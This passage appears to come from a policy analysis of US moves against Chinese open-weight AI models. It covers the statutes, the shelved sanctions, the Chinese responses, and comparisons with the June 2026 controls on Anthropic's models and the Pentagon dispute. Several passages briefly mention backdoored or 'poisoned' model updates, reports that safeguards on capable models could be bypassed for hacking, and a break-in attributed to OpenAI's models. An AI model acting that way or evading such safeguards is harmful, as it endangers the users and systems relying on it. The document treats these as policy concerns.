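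The statement never mentions China. CNAS (2026) criticised this omission in an August commentary that opposed both banning Chinese models and ignoring their risks. The omission makes the argument general enough to apply to a model from any country. But the reported proposal in Washington was to restrict Chinese models, which a government could do without restricting any American open-weight model. The signatories defended all open-weight models, although most of the official criticism concerned Chinese ones, and they did not address whether a model's maker deserves trust.

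Silence about China may also have made it easier for companies with different interests to sign. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, open or closed. Microsoft rents out computers to run them on. Meta, Arcee AI and Reflection are American developers of open-weight models, so they need such models to stay legal but might gain customers if the Chinese ones disappeared. Their signatures are therefore stronger evidence of support for open-weight models in general than for Chinese ones.

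Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told Axios on 21 July that excellent open models "should be used", referring to Chinese ones. Huanqiu's *致信总统表达立场，坚持要用中国模型，美初创企业反对搞涉中国AI禁令* (2026) also reports his argument that a world with a single model would have a single point of failure and be very fragile. Asked about distillation, he compared it to the way people learn from each other. That comparison explains why distillation is useful but does not address the charge that Moonshot used covert access and broke the terms of service. Huang had a second interest in the matter, because Kratsios had accused Moonshot of using restricted Nvidia chips.

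In August, when Meta released an open-weight model, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a post that used Chinese competition to argue for relaxing rules on American companies, including his own. He wanted the United States and its allies to lead in open AI, and complained that American laboratories face restrictions on training data that foreign ones do not. "US policy must reduce this additional friction," he wrote, according to KrASIA.

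### The companies that sell closed models

American companies that sell closed models did not publicly support a ban, though they would have had the most reason to if the security argument were mainly a cover for protecting American companies. OpenAI and Google joined the joint statement over the weekend after its release, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). OpenAI had also been accusing Chinese developers of distillation for months. The two positions are compatible because a company can object to how a competitor made a model without wanting to outlaw its use. They also closely match the White House's own positions.

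Anthropic did not sign. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes it as the only leading AI laboratory to refuse, which left it alone in defending a business model it shares with OpenAI and Google. Some critics accused the company of wanting a ban to protect its sales. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated banning open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities were "a public good".

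Amodei described two fears, and a model's national origin mattered only to the first. His main fear was that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. This danger depends heavily on which government has the model, but not on whether the model is open or American businesses use it. The most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army. His second fear was that people would use capable models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Open weights could make this worse wherever they come from. He argued that banning American businesses from using the models would not help, because the criminals who would misuse them are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

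He proposed three measures instead: keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, stopping large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also disputed the joint statement's claim that wide access helps defenders. He thought that in biology an attacker might move quickly while the defence took years.

The first two measures would hinder Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and Anthropic was the alleged victim of Moonshot's distillation. The third would also apply to Anthropic, though a large company can afford testing more easily than a small one. These interests are reasons to check Amodei's claims, such as how much distillation helps, but his point that a ban on business use would miss criminals is valid regardless of who makes it. That point does not address backdoors or dependence, which are risks to legitimate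 businesses.

Some reports fit this picture less well. Guancha's *白宫被警告：若封禁中国模型，硅谷百家企业瞬间完蛋* (2026), summarising Politico, says that large companies such as Anthropic kept urging tighter restrictions on Chinese AI developers on national security grounds. This is consistent with Amodei's statement if the restrictions concern chips and distillation. Public statements are evidence against the commercial explanation, but they do not rule it out because they cannot show what any company asked for in private.

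### Beijing's replies

Chinese officials mostly answered that the United States had turned trade into a security matter. On 23 July Lin Jian, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, said that China opposed politicising technology and trade. Four days later, the Chinese Ministry of Commerce published *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), the Chinese government's first direct response to the accusation against Moonshot. The ministry said that Washington had no evidence and no legal basis, and was behaving like a hegemon.

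The ministry gave two reasons to doubt the charge. The American and Chinese models were released a short time apart, and some Chinese models were already among the best in the world. The second reason is weak, because a company that distils another's model may also be good at its own research. The ministry then accused American companies of distilling Chinese models and called the American position a double standard. In effect, it asked whether Washington would say the same about an American developer, which is a fair question. But it named no American company and gave no examples, even though it had just complained about accusations without evidence.

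The ministry also quoted American opponents of restrictions. It cited the startups' letter and said that some large American multinationals wanted companies to be free to use Chinese models. Huang had said this, but the joint statement had not. In August, *No Barriers Can Stop Open-source AI Tide* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, opened with both letters. These citations could embarrass the signatories in Washington, but a position is not right or wrong because of who agrees with it. The same applies to Anthropic's position on distillation, which American officials share.

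The state-run Global Times published a harsher version. *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026) cites experts who attributed the talk of a ban to American anxiety about losing a technological monopoly and predicted that restrictions would be hard to enforce and would hurt American companies. Much of this resembled what the American startups were saying. China's interest is plain, since its companies want foreign users and its government wants influence. The Foreign Ministry called AI a potential public good for all humanity, but also credited China's progress to "self-reliance", a term from its policy of technological competition.

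### Rivalry as common ground

American opponents of a ban rarely disputed that the United States was in a race with China. The startups said American leadership required both world-class American open-weight models and continued access to foreign ones. The joint statement has American leadership in its title and warns that premature restrictions could "drive innovation overseas". Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that rules penalising open-weight systems would give other countries the lead in them.

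David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser and still co-chairman of the president's science council, took the argument furthest. He responded to Kimi K3's launch by attacking American rules, including bans on new data centres and a proposal for agencies to approve models before release. *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (Axios, 2026) quotes him as writing, "This is how you lose the AI race." Sacks saw Chinese progress as a reason to loosen restrictions on American models, whereas Cotton thought it justified tighter ones on Chinese models.

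This suggests wide agreement that China was the overarching rival, but not that open-weight models were a threat. People who agreed about China could still disagree about whether a cheap Chinese model strengthened or weakened the American economy. Some may have chosen their language to persuade the Trump administration, so their letters are better evidence of what they thought would work than of what they believed.

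The choice is a drawback for anyone who wants lasting access to Chinese models, because the startups' argument depends on no American model being as good and as cheap. If one appears, an official could accept everything the startups said about American leadership and still restrict the Chinese models. The arguments about competition and customers' control would hold up better, because they concern what people can do with downloaded weights rather than which country is ahead.

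## The legal record: what the United States proposed and what it did

Americans who agreed that China was a rival still disagreed about how their government should respond to Chinese models. So far, the government has done much less than officials discussed. Congress has banned Chinese AI from military systems and DeepSeek from the intelligence agencies' systems. But no federal law or order stops an ordinary American business from downloading Qwen or Kimi and building a product on it.

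The table sorts the main measures by how far they had progressed in early December 2026. Most depend on a model's origin, and a few on how people use it or how its developer behaved.

| Measure | Legal instrument | Whom it binds or would bind | What it turns on | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence act, section 1532 | Statute | The Pentagon and its contractors | Origin, within military work | Adopted: law since December 2025 |
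| Defence act, section 6604 | Statute | Intelligence agencies | Origin (DeepSeek by name) | Adopted: law since December 2025 |
| State device bans | Governors' orders | State employees | Origin | Adopted from January 2025 |
| Money to test Chinese models | Appropriation | A federal standards institute | Origin selects the models; the tests measure capability | Adopted for fiscal year 2026 |
| Joint advisory on distillation | Advice | Nobody | Conduct of six Chinese companies | Adopted: September 2026 |
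| Hawley's import and export bill | Bill | Everyone in the United States | Origin | Proposed: not law |
| No Adversarial AI Act | Bill | Federal agencies | Origin | Proposed: not law |
| Huizenga's distillation bill | Bill | Federal officials, then the companies they identify | Conduct, in China and Russia | Proposed: not law |
| Open-Source AI Leadership Act | Bill | The Commerce Department | Origin | Proposed: passed a House subcommittee |
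| House report's recommendations | Committee report | Nobody, unless Congress or the president acts | Mostly origin, sometimes combined with use | Proposed: November 2026 |
| Disclosure of Chinese models | Possibly a regulation | American companies that use them | Origin | Under discussion: November 2026 |
| More Entity Listings, or sanctions | Commerce or Treasury order | Americans who deal with the companies | Origin and conduct | Discussed, then shelved |
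| Liability for hosting companies | Executive order | American cloud companies | Origin | Dropped in 2025 |
| Supply-chain rules | Commerce regulation | American users and sellers | Origin | Dropped in 2025 |
| Advisory against using Chinese models | Advice | Nobody | Origin | Dropped in 2025 |

### Bans on the government's own systems

The broadest rule now in force is section 1532 of the defence act for fiscal year 2026. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) explains that it bars the Pentagon from using or acquiring AI systems from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and requires it to remove any it already has. The ban also covers contractors' work under defence or intelligence contracts, according to the law firm Freshfields, so a company that writes software for the Pentagon could apparently still use Qwen to answer its other customers' emails. The defence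 secretary can waive the ban case by case for purposes such as scientific research.

The Act defines forbidden AI mainly by its developer. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists DeepSeek, its parent High Flyer and companies associated with High Flyer. It also includes companies that appear on certain government lists or are subject to foreign influence. This definition treats DeepSeek's app the same as DeepSeek's weights on a Pentagon server, although only the app sends data to China. That is easier to defend for the armed forces than it would be elsewhere, because even a very unlikely backdoor in military software could be disastrous.

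The ban is harder to apply to derivative models. If an American company adapts Kimi, it is unclear whether Moonshot or the American company "developed" the result. Freshfields tells contractors to look into the origins and ownership of the AI they use, which suggests that renaming a model does not exempt it. But in July 2026, seven months after the ban became law, Senator Cotton complained that defence contractors were using Cursor's Kimi-based tool.

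AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604* describes a narrower companion rule, which bans DeepSeek from the intelligence agencies' systems and gave the director of national intelligence 60 days to write initial standards. The governors of Texas, New York and Virginia had already barred DeepSeek from government devices in January and February 2025. Their orders fit the concern about data well, because they mainly stop state employees from installing an app that sends what they type to China.

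Civilian federal agencies have no equivalent ban. In June 2025, members of both parties introduced the No Adversarial AI Act in the House and Senate. It would stop agencies from buying or deploying AI developed in the same four countries, according to The Star's *China-tied AI tools like DeepSeek face US federal ban over 'threat'* (2025). Agencies could make exceptions with approval from Congress and the White House budget office, the trade site MeriTalk reports. The bill's House sponsors were John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the Select Committee on China, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, then its senior Democrat. Moolenaar introduced it by saying "We are in a new Cold War", which is almost a textbook case of macrosecuritization.

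The bill has not become law, and at least one agency has since done what the bill would forbid. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report, says that a federal website used an Alibaba model to let people search proposed regulations, even though the FBI had accused Alibaba of copying Anthropic's technology.

### Bills that reached further

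Senator Josh Hawley proposed the broadest measure in early 2025, shortly after DeepSeek released R1. His Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act would have banned imports of AI technology and intellectual property developed in China, starting 180 days after it became law. It would also have banned exports of American AI to China. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* notes that the export ban covered open-source models, which the Biden administration had left out of its own export controls.

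The bill's import ban would be hard to apply to open-weight models because downloads, unlike shipments of base stations, do not pass through customs. Read literally, the ban would also spare anyone who had downloaded R1 before the deadline and anyone in the country who later copied it from them. Just Security expected trade controls on open models to be "porous and ineffective" and preferred to judge each model by its risks, with only vetted researchers getting access to the most dangerous ones. That approach would work for developers whom American regulators can reach, but it would not prevent Moonshot from publishing any model it chose.

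In April 2026 Representative Bill Huizenga drafted a bill against improperly copying American models through mass queries. It would direct the government to identify Chinese and Russian organisations that do this, and to consider putting them on the Entity List or imposing sanctions, according to Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026). Because the bill targets conduct, it would not penalise a Chinese company that did no such copying, whereas Hawley's would ban that company's models anyway. But the draft still depends partly on origin, since it would not cover a French or American company that did the same copying.

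Representative Gabe Evans introduced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act (H.R. 10152), which would direct the Commerce Department to encourage the use of American open models by identifying barriers and working with companies (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee*, 2026). It would also publicise the risks of Chinese models, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The bill would not restrict anyone. It passed the subcommittee on 1 September and went on to the full committee. In mid-September, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the eleven bills that had cleared committee had reached the House floor.

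For fiscal year 2026, Congress gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) $10 million to evaluate the capabilities and vulnerabilities of China's leading models and estimate how far they trail American ones, according to The Star's *US lawmakers move to mandate first comprehensive review of China’s AI capabilities* (2026). The funding covers only evaluations of Chinese models, but the results could favour those models.

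### Options that officials considered and put aside

The Trump administration discussed stronger measures in private. On 20 July 2026 Axios described four that officials had considered the year before:

- The Commerce Department would add several Chinese AI laboratories to the Entity List.
- The National Security Agency and the White House's cyber director would issue an advisory that discouraged American companies from using Chinese models.
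- An executive order would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach.
- Commerce would use its powers over domestic supply chains to write rules against Chinese open-source models.

Although the hosting order looks the mildest because it sets a condition instead of a ban, a cautious cloud company's lawyers would probably have told the company to drop every Chinese model. Friis and Lysne's argument about Huawei applies here too, because nobody can inspect a complicated system well enough to guarantee that it hides nothing. The condition would have been just as hard to meet for American models, but the order did not apply it to them.

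According to Axios, officials who wanted to keep regulation from stifling innovation killed all four. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Creative Collaboration, 2026) summarizes a June Reuters report that described a different obstacle. An interagency committee had approved listing DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies in 2025, but the administration held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, and both could be true, since a proposal can have several opponents.

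Kimi K3 revived the discussion. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote in July that sanctions and Entity Listings would be "on the table" if Chinese companies' covert distillation amounted to intellectual property theft, and Uren thought some new listings seemed certain. None had followed by 18 November, when Reuters reported that officials had stopped short of punishing Chinese AI companies. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises the New York Times, says the White House chief of staff, Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick debated sanctions and trade bans for weeks, then backed off for the time being after Silicon Valley objected.

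One of Axios' sources said that leading American AI laboratories or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open-source models every three to five months. If accurate, this supports the commercial explanation and contrasts with what the same laboratories say publicly. But the source was anonymous and did not name the companies, and the requests evidently kept failing.

In August the White House finished a framework under which developers can voluntarily submit advanced models for government review before release. It excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, told Axios that the use of Chinese models was a separate fight over access and procurement. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the administration seemed more afraid of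 "a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition.

Most recently, the Treasury and the White House science office have discussed requiring companies to state on their websites that they use Chinese models, three people told Reuters. According to AsiaOne, the aim is to discourage such use without new restrictions that could anger industry or Beijing. Officials would have to decide how much a company must change a model before it no longer has to disclose it. For example, Thomson Reuters, which owns Reuters, uses a version of the Chinese model Qwen that it says it has "substantially retrained".

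### What an Entity Listing does to a public file

Adding Chinese laboratories to the Entity List would require anyone exporting controlled American chips, software or technical data to them to get a licence. It would not in itself forbid buying or using the laboratories' products. Axios wrote in July that a listing would effectively cut off American access to their models without a licence, which goes further than the list's direct legal effect.

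Zhipu's case shows the difference between restricting exports to a company and restricting the use of its models. The Commerce Department listed Zhipu in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Eighteen months later, Hugging Face used the company's GLM 5.2 model to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's models. Downloading a public file sends no American goods to Zhipu, and running the model on one's own hardware sends the company nothing. The listing did not stop Zhipu from improving its models either. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, NIST has called the newest one the most capable open-weight model for hacking yet released. Outsiders cannot tell how much better it would have been if Zhipu could have bought American chips freely.

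Huawei suffered far more from its 2019 listing because it depended on American chips to make the equipment it sold. A listing could also slow a laboratory's next model, though less than it slowed Huawei, since the United States already restricts sales of the best chips to all Chinese companies. It could deter American partners too. A cloud company working with a listed Chinese developer to fix a fault might send it technical details, and would have to find out whether that counted as an export. Some companies would drop the model rather than pay for legal advice.

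Treasury sanctions could go further by forbidding Americans to do business with Moonshot at all. American cloud providers would then be unable to sign the agreement that Moonshot's licence requires of large hosts. Sanctions might still not apply to someone who already has the weights and pays Moonshot nothing. The emergency-powers statute behind most sanctions also has an exemption for "informational materials", which judges relied on when they blocked Trump's first TikTok order in 2020. It is an open question whether model weights qualify.

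An Entity Listing therefore mainly affects the developer and affects users only indirectly. It could be a reasonable punishment for distillation or a way to slow a competitor, but it does almost nothing to protect against a backdoor in a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

### Advice and recommendations

In 2025, officials dropped a planned advisory that would have discouraged American businesses from using Chinese models. The advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI issued in September 2026 is about distillation. Its three immediate recommendations are for American AI companies: detect suspicious accounts, share intelligence with each other, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers. None of the three is for companies such as Airbnb to stop using Qwen. The agencies described the danger as one to "U.S. technological leadership", so they wanted to protect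 the American lead rather than the people who run the models.

The advisory is not binding, but it may matter later because Bessent had made sanctions conditional on theft, and three security agencies have now accused six companies of it by name. The advisory also carries out some of the promises in Michael Kratsios's April memorandum. ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems* lists the memorandum's plans, which included sharing information with American AI companies, helping them coordinate and exploring ways to hold foreign actors accountable.

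In November the two House committees grouped their twelve recommendations under five headings: building an American alternative, knowing which models are running, sharing threat information, penalizing illicit extraction, and setting lasting rules with allies. Smalley reports that the recommendations would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The infrastructure ban would have the widest effect, because private companies run much of the country's power and communications. It depends on both a model's origin and its use, so a power company might have to keep Qwen out of its control systems but could perhaps still use it to draft newsletters.

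The chairmen express alarm in their foreword, but none of the main recommendations would forbid an ordinary company to use a Chinese model. The chairmen also asked Trump to give American developers of open-weight models access to federal computing resources and to have agencies use their products. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reports that they made this request hours after the president returned from a notably warm meeting with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen.

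They may also have seen a general ban as impractical. Chan told CNBC, as Slashdot quotes him, that the government could restrict its own agencies and contractors, but that banning the models was "ultimately impossible" because anyone can download the weights. He also said a ban might raise free-speech problems. "Impossible" is a little too strong, since a law could still forbid companies to use the models, and large companies would mostly obey.

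### Exceptional measures or ordinary government?

Most of the measures the United States adopted are ordinary. In many industries, governments test products, warn companies about fraudulent accounts and publish reports without making an exception to any rule.

The defence act is harder to classify. Any customer may refuse a supplier, and armies have good reasons to be selective. But federal agencies normally exclude a supplier only after giving it notice, an explanation and a chance to reply, and Congress skipped those steps when it named DeepSeek. It had done the same to Huawei in section 889 of the 2019 defence act, which Freshfields calls the most notable earlier example of such bans. Huawei sued, arguing that Congress had punished it without a trial. A federal judge in Texas rejected the claim in 2020, partly because no company has a right to government contracts.

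Section 1532 is thus at most mildly exceptional. Congress set aside a supplier's usual protections, but it did so in an area where those protections are weak, and it allowed waivers. Such bans were also unusual when Congress applied one to Huawei, but repetition had made them familiar by the time it applied one to DeepSeek.

Hawley's import ban would have been plainly extraordinary, since it would have applied to everyone without any evidence about a particular model. The hosting order would, in practice, have been extraordinary too, but neither took effect. A disclosure rule would fall between ordinary and extraordinary measures. On paper it would resemble the country-of-origin labels that shops have long put on goods, but officials discussed it as a way to discourage use of the product.

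### Partial, failed or still under way

Securitization looks partial when each audience is considered separately. Congress accepted the claim for military and intelligence systems and gave it legal force. Congress has not accepted the claim for civilian agencies, and neither Congress nor the White House has accepted it for private business. This resembles the niche securitization that Friis and Lysne found in Europe's treatment of Huawei.

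The president's decisions support the view that the securitization failed. His administration had an approved list with DeepSeek on it and did not use it. It dropped four proposals in 2025, backed away from sanctions in 2026, and left open models out of its framework. An administration that believed Chinese weights endangered the nation's survival would be unlikely to let relations with Beijing or complaints from startups decide the matter. But it reportedly held back because of innovation, diplomacy and industry pressure, not because it had found the models safe. It put other priorities ahead of the security claim without anyone refuting that claim. It may also be too early to call the securitization a failure, since DeepSeek released R1 less than two years ago and the first Huawei ban came six years after the House warning about the company.

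The Paris School would question whether a ban is the right thing to look for. In July, one of Axios' sources said that "what's actually happening is slower and more durable", and mentioned procurement rules, threats of Entity Listings and public pressure on American companies. On this account, a business under enough pressure eventually decides that a cheap Chinese model is not worth the trouble, and courts have little to review.

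That is plausible, but if every questionnaire and advisory counts as securitization, no evidence could disprove it. A stricter test would count a routine step only if it singles out models by origin and leaves someone with fewer options. Section 1532 and the state device bans pass this test. The joint advisory does not, at least so far, and Evans's bill would not either, because a company could read the government's warnings and go on using Kimi. The pressure had not visibly reduced demand by October, when the three most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese, according to AsiaOne.

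"Partial" is the most accurate label on the present record, because the security claim has changed which models the government may use but not which ones private companies may use. The routine account is better treated as a prediction about those companies.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Moolenaar, Garbarino and Cotton will lose their chairmanships and the power to call hearings and direct investigations. The bans in the defence act will stay in force, however, and Krishnamoorthi's support for the No Adversarial AI Act shows that restrictions on government use have backing in both parties. The next annual defence act may matter more than any separate bill, because Congress passes one every year whichever party is in charge. Drafts for fiscal year 2027 contain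 provisions on AI procurement and on adversaries' AI capabilities, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

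## Comparison cases: other developers' nationalities and other governments

No federal law stops an American business from using the Chinese model Kimi K3, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic, a San Francisco company, to switch off its two most advanced models. A government can therefore treat a model as a security threat even when its developer is domestic. It is harder to tell how much having a Chinese developer adds to the perceived threat. Comparing how Washington treats models from different countries can help show this, as can looking at how other governments responded to the same Chinese models.

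### American open weights before DeepSeek

American politicians worried about open-weight models well before the best ones were Chinese. In early 2023 Meta gave researchers access to LLaMA, and the weights leaked within about a week. That June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to complain that criminals could use the model for fraud, malware and harassment. Hawley later proposed the ban on importing Chinese AI.

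President Biden's October 2023 order on AI told the Commerce Department to study AI models with public weights. The department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, reported in July 2024. It assessed marginal risk, meaning the added danger from public weights compared with what people can already do with closed models or a search engine. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions, and advised the government to keep collecting evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew.

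California's legislature went further with SB 1047, a bill covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent their models from causing mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Meta and many researchers objected that no developer could promise this for weights that others can alter. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that it regulated models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings.

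Nearly all of this was risk-based by the tests that separate threat, risk and ordinary politics. The arguments didn't require an enemy, and the proposed remedies were evaluation and care. China appeared mostly as a possible user of American weights, especially after Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool on Llama. In 2026, by contrast, the House chairmen described an adversary with a plan. The models' national origin may explain the change, but so may their abilities, since the models of 2024 were much worse at hacking.

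The debate over American open-weight models continues. In August 2026, Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* cited Chinese competition as a reason to oppose a proposal to restrict what American developers may publish. It said that Chinese models had made up 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face over the previous year, and predicted that restrictions would push the rest of the world further towards them.

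### The June 2026 export controls

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use its Mythos and Fable models. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that the requirement covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models worldwide.

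The reason was the models' capabilities. According to public reports, another American company had warned officials that researchers could bypass the safeguards and access the models' full hacking abilities, such as finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them.

The letter departed from established rules in at least two ways. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting someone use software remotely is not an export, and a bill to give the department power over remote access was still pending in Congress. The letter also relied partly on a rule meant to keep American goods from the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia, but the letter applied to every foreigner in the world. Mayer Brown calls this unprecedented. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

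Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that the decision had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026). DeepSeek's case received more deliberation, since an interagency committee approved adding the company to the Entity List before the administration held the listing back.

On 26 June Lutnick let a group of "trusted partners" use Mythos again. He then withdrew the controls altogether, citing a new evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Public access resumed on 1 July, less than three weeks after the first letter.

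This was an extraordinary measure, and the developer's nationality had nothing to do with it. Nationality mattered because the letter divided users into Americans and foreigners, and because of the fear that a hostile state might obtain the models.

The American models were more dangerous than Moonshot's, which may help explain why Washington seemed harsher with an American company. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint British and American test in July in which models tried to exploit 41 recent flaws in a piece of browser software. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the most capable closed models did so on about twenty of the flaws. The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have got the same results. The Commerce Department also had a practical reason to write to Anthropic, which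 could comply by switching off its servers. Moonshot could not withdraw K3 that way once the weights were public.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The other American case began as a contract dispute. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

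On 27 February 2026 President Trump wrote that Anthropic was putting "our Troops in danger, and our National Security in JEOPARDY", and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. This is at least as clear a securitizing move as anything he has said about a Chinese model. Within days Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) calls the designation unprecedented and reports the company's claim that it lost billions of dollars in business.

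The courts disagreed about whether these laws could apply to such a company. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The law before her defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Lin held that the law was aimed at covert acts, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by insisting on contract terms. She also found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it.

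A month later, in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of three judges upheld the designation under the other law. That law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it, which makes it much easier to apply to an American company. The majority decided that no bad motive was necessary and that what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it" (quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had been thinking of "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, any contractor able to enforce limits that the Pentagon considers unreasonable becomes a security risk. CCIA, a technology trade association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, shares that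 worry.

The Pentagon's concern had some basis. The D.C. Circuit found that Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped government users' tasks more than once, and that a dispute over an operation abroad had left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would work as needed. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the government, argued after the first ruling that a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*). An army needs equipment that works in battle, but that need would more easily justify buying from another supplier, which Anthropic had offered to help with, than applying a label associated with saboteurs.

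Circumstances also helped the government in April, when the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed one company's financial losses against having judges manage the Pentagon's access to AI "during an active military conflict".

Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October. Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that Congress's statements point to different threats from those the majority had in mind. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing. The two rulings can both stand for now on the meaning of "supply-chain risk" because they interpret different laws, but they conflict on whether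 the government retaliated against Anthropic for its views.

### The same suspicion without a foreign government

The government's arguments in the California case resemble the ones about Chinese weights. In March a Pentagon official said Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later he no longer made that claim, and by the summer the government's lawyers were arguing that the company might supply a "poisoned" update. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that Anthropic could not access its models once the Pentagon had installed them on national security systems. The main risk to the Pentagon therefore came from the next version, as it does for a company that self-hosts Qwen.

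Judge Lin answered that many software suppliers could slip something harmful into an update. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining argument was that it distrusted Anthropic because of the company's public statements.

Officials distrust Chinese developers because of the government those developers answer to. In both disputes the technical danger was general, and the reason for suspecting a particular company came from outside the model. The two suspicions are not equally reasonable, because a law that obliges companies to help an intelligence service is better evidence of possible sabotage than an argument about contract terms. Still, the Pentagon made a very similar claim about an American developer and has so far won in one court and lost in another. That dispute partly tests the fifth question for judging a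 case, which is whether the claim would stand if the developer were American.

The Pentagon, however, had to write a memorandum about Anthropic and defend it before judges, and Lin described the record as "slim". But section 1532 of the defence act required no finding about any Chinese model, so Chinese origin alone is enough to exclude a model from military work.

### Open models from America and France

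In August 2026 the White House left American open-weight models out of its voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). If openness alone alarmed officials, they should also have treated American open-weight models more harshly.

Reports differ slightly about the exemption. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) describes it as covering open models, whereas *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) refers to open models made by American companies. Outsiders could not check which was right, because the White House had still not published the framework in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The difference may matter little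 in practice, because a voluntary American scheme was unlikely to receive Kimi K3 before its release anyway.

The exemption is odd from a security point of view, because testing before release is most useful for a model that its developer cannot take back afterwards. Officials may have reasoned that American open models were not yet good enough at hacking to need testing. China's state news agency Xinhua, citing American media, reported that open models could still face review later if their abilities improved sharply. Alternatively, officials may have wanted to avoid slowing down American competitors to Qwen and Kimi.

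The most useful comparison would be a foreign open-weight model that is not Chinese. The Next Web reported that Mistral, a Paris company, released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October 2026. No prominent American official appears to have called for restrictions on it. France is an American ally, and Congress does not worry about French law as it does about Chinese law. So foreign origin alone does not seem to be enough for officials to treat a model as a threat, and when they say "foreign" they mostly mean "Chinese". But Large 4 also has far fewer American users than Qwen, so politicians have little reason to speak about it.

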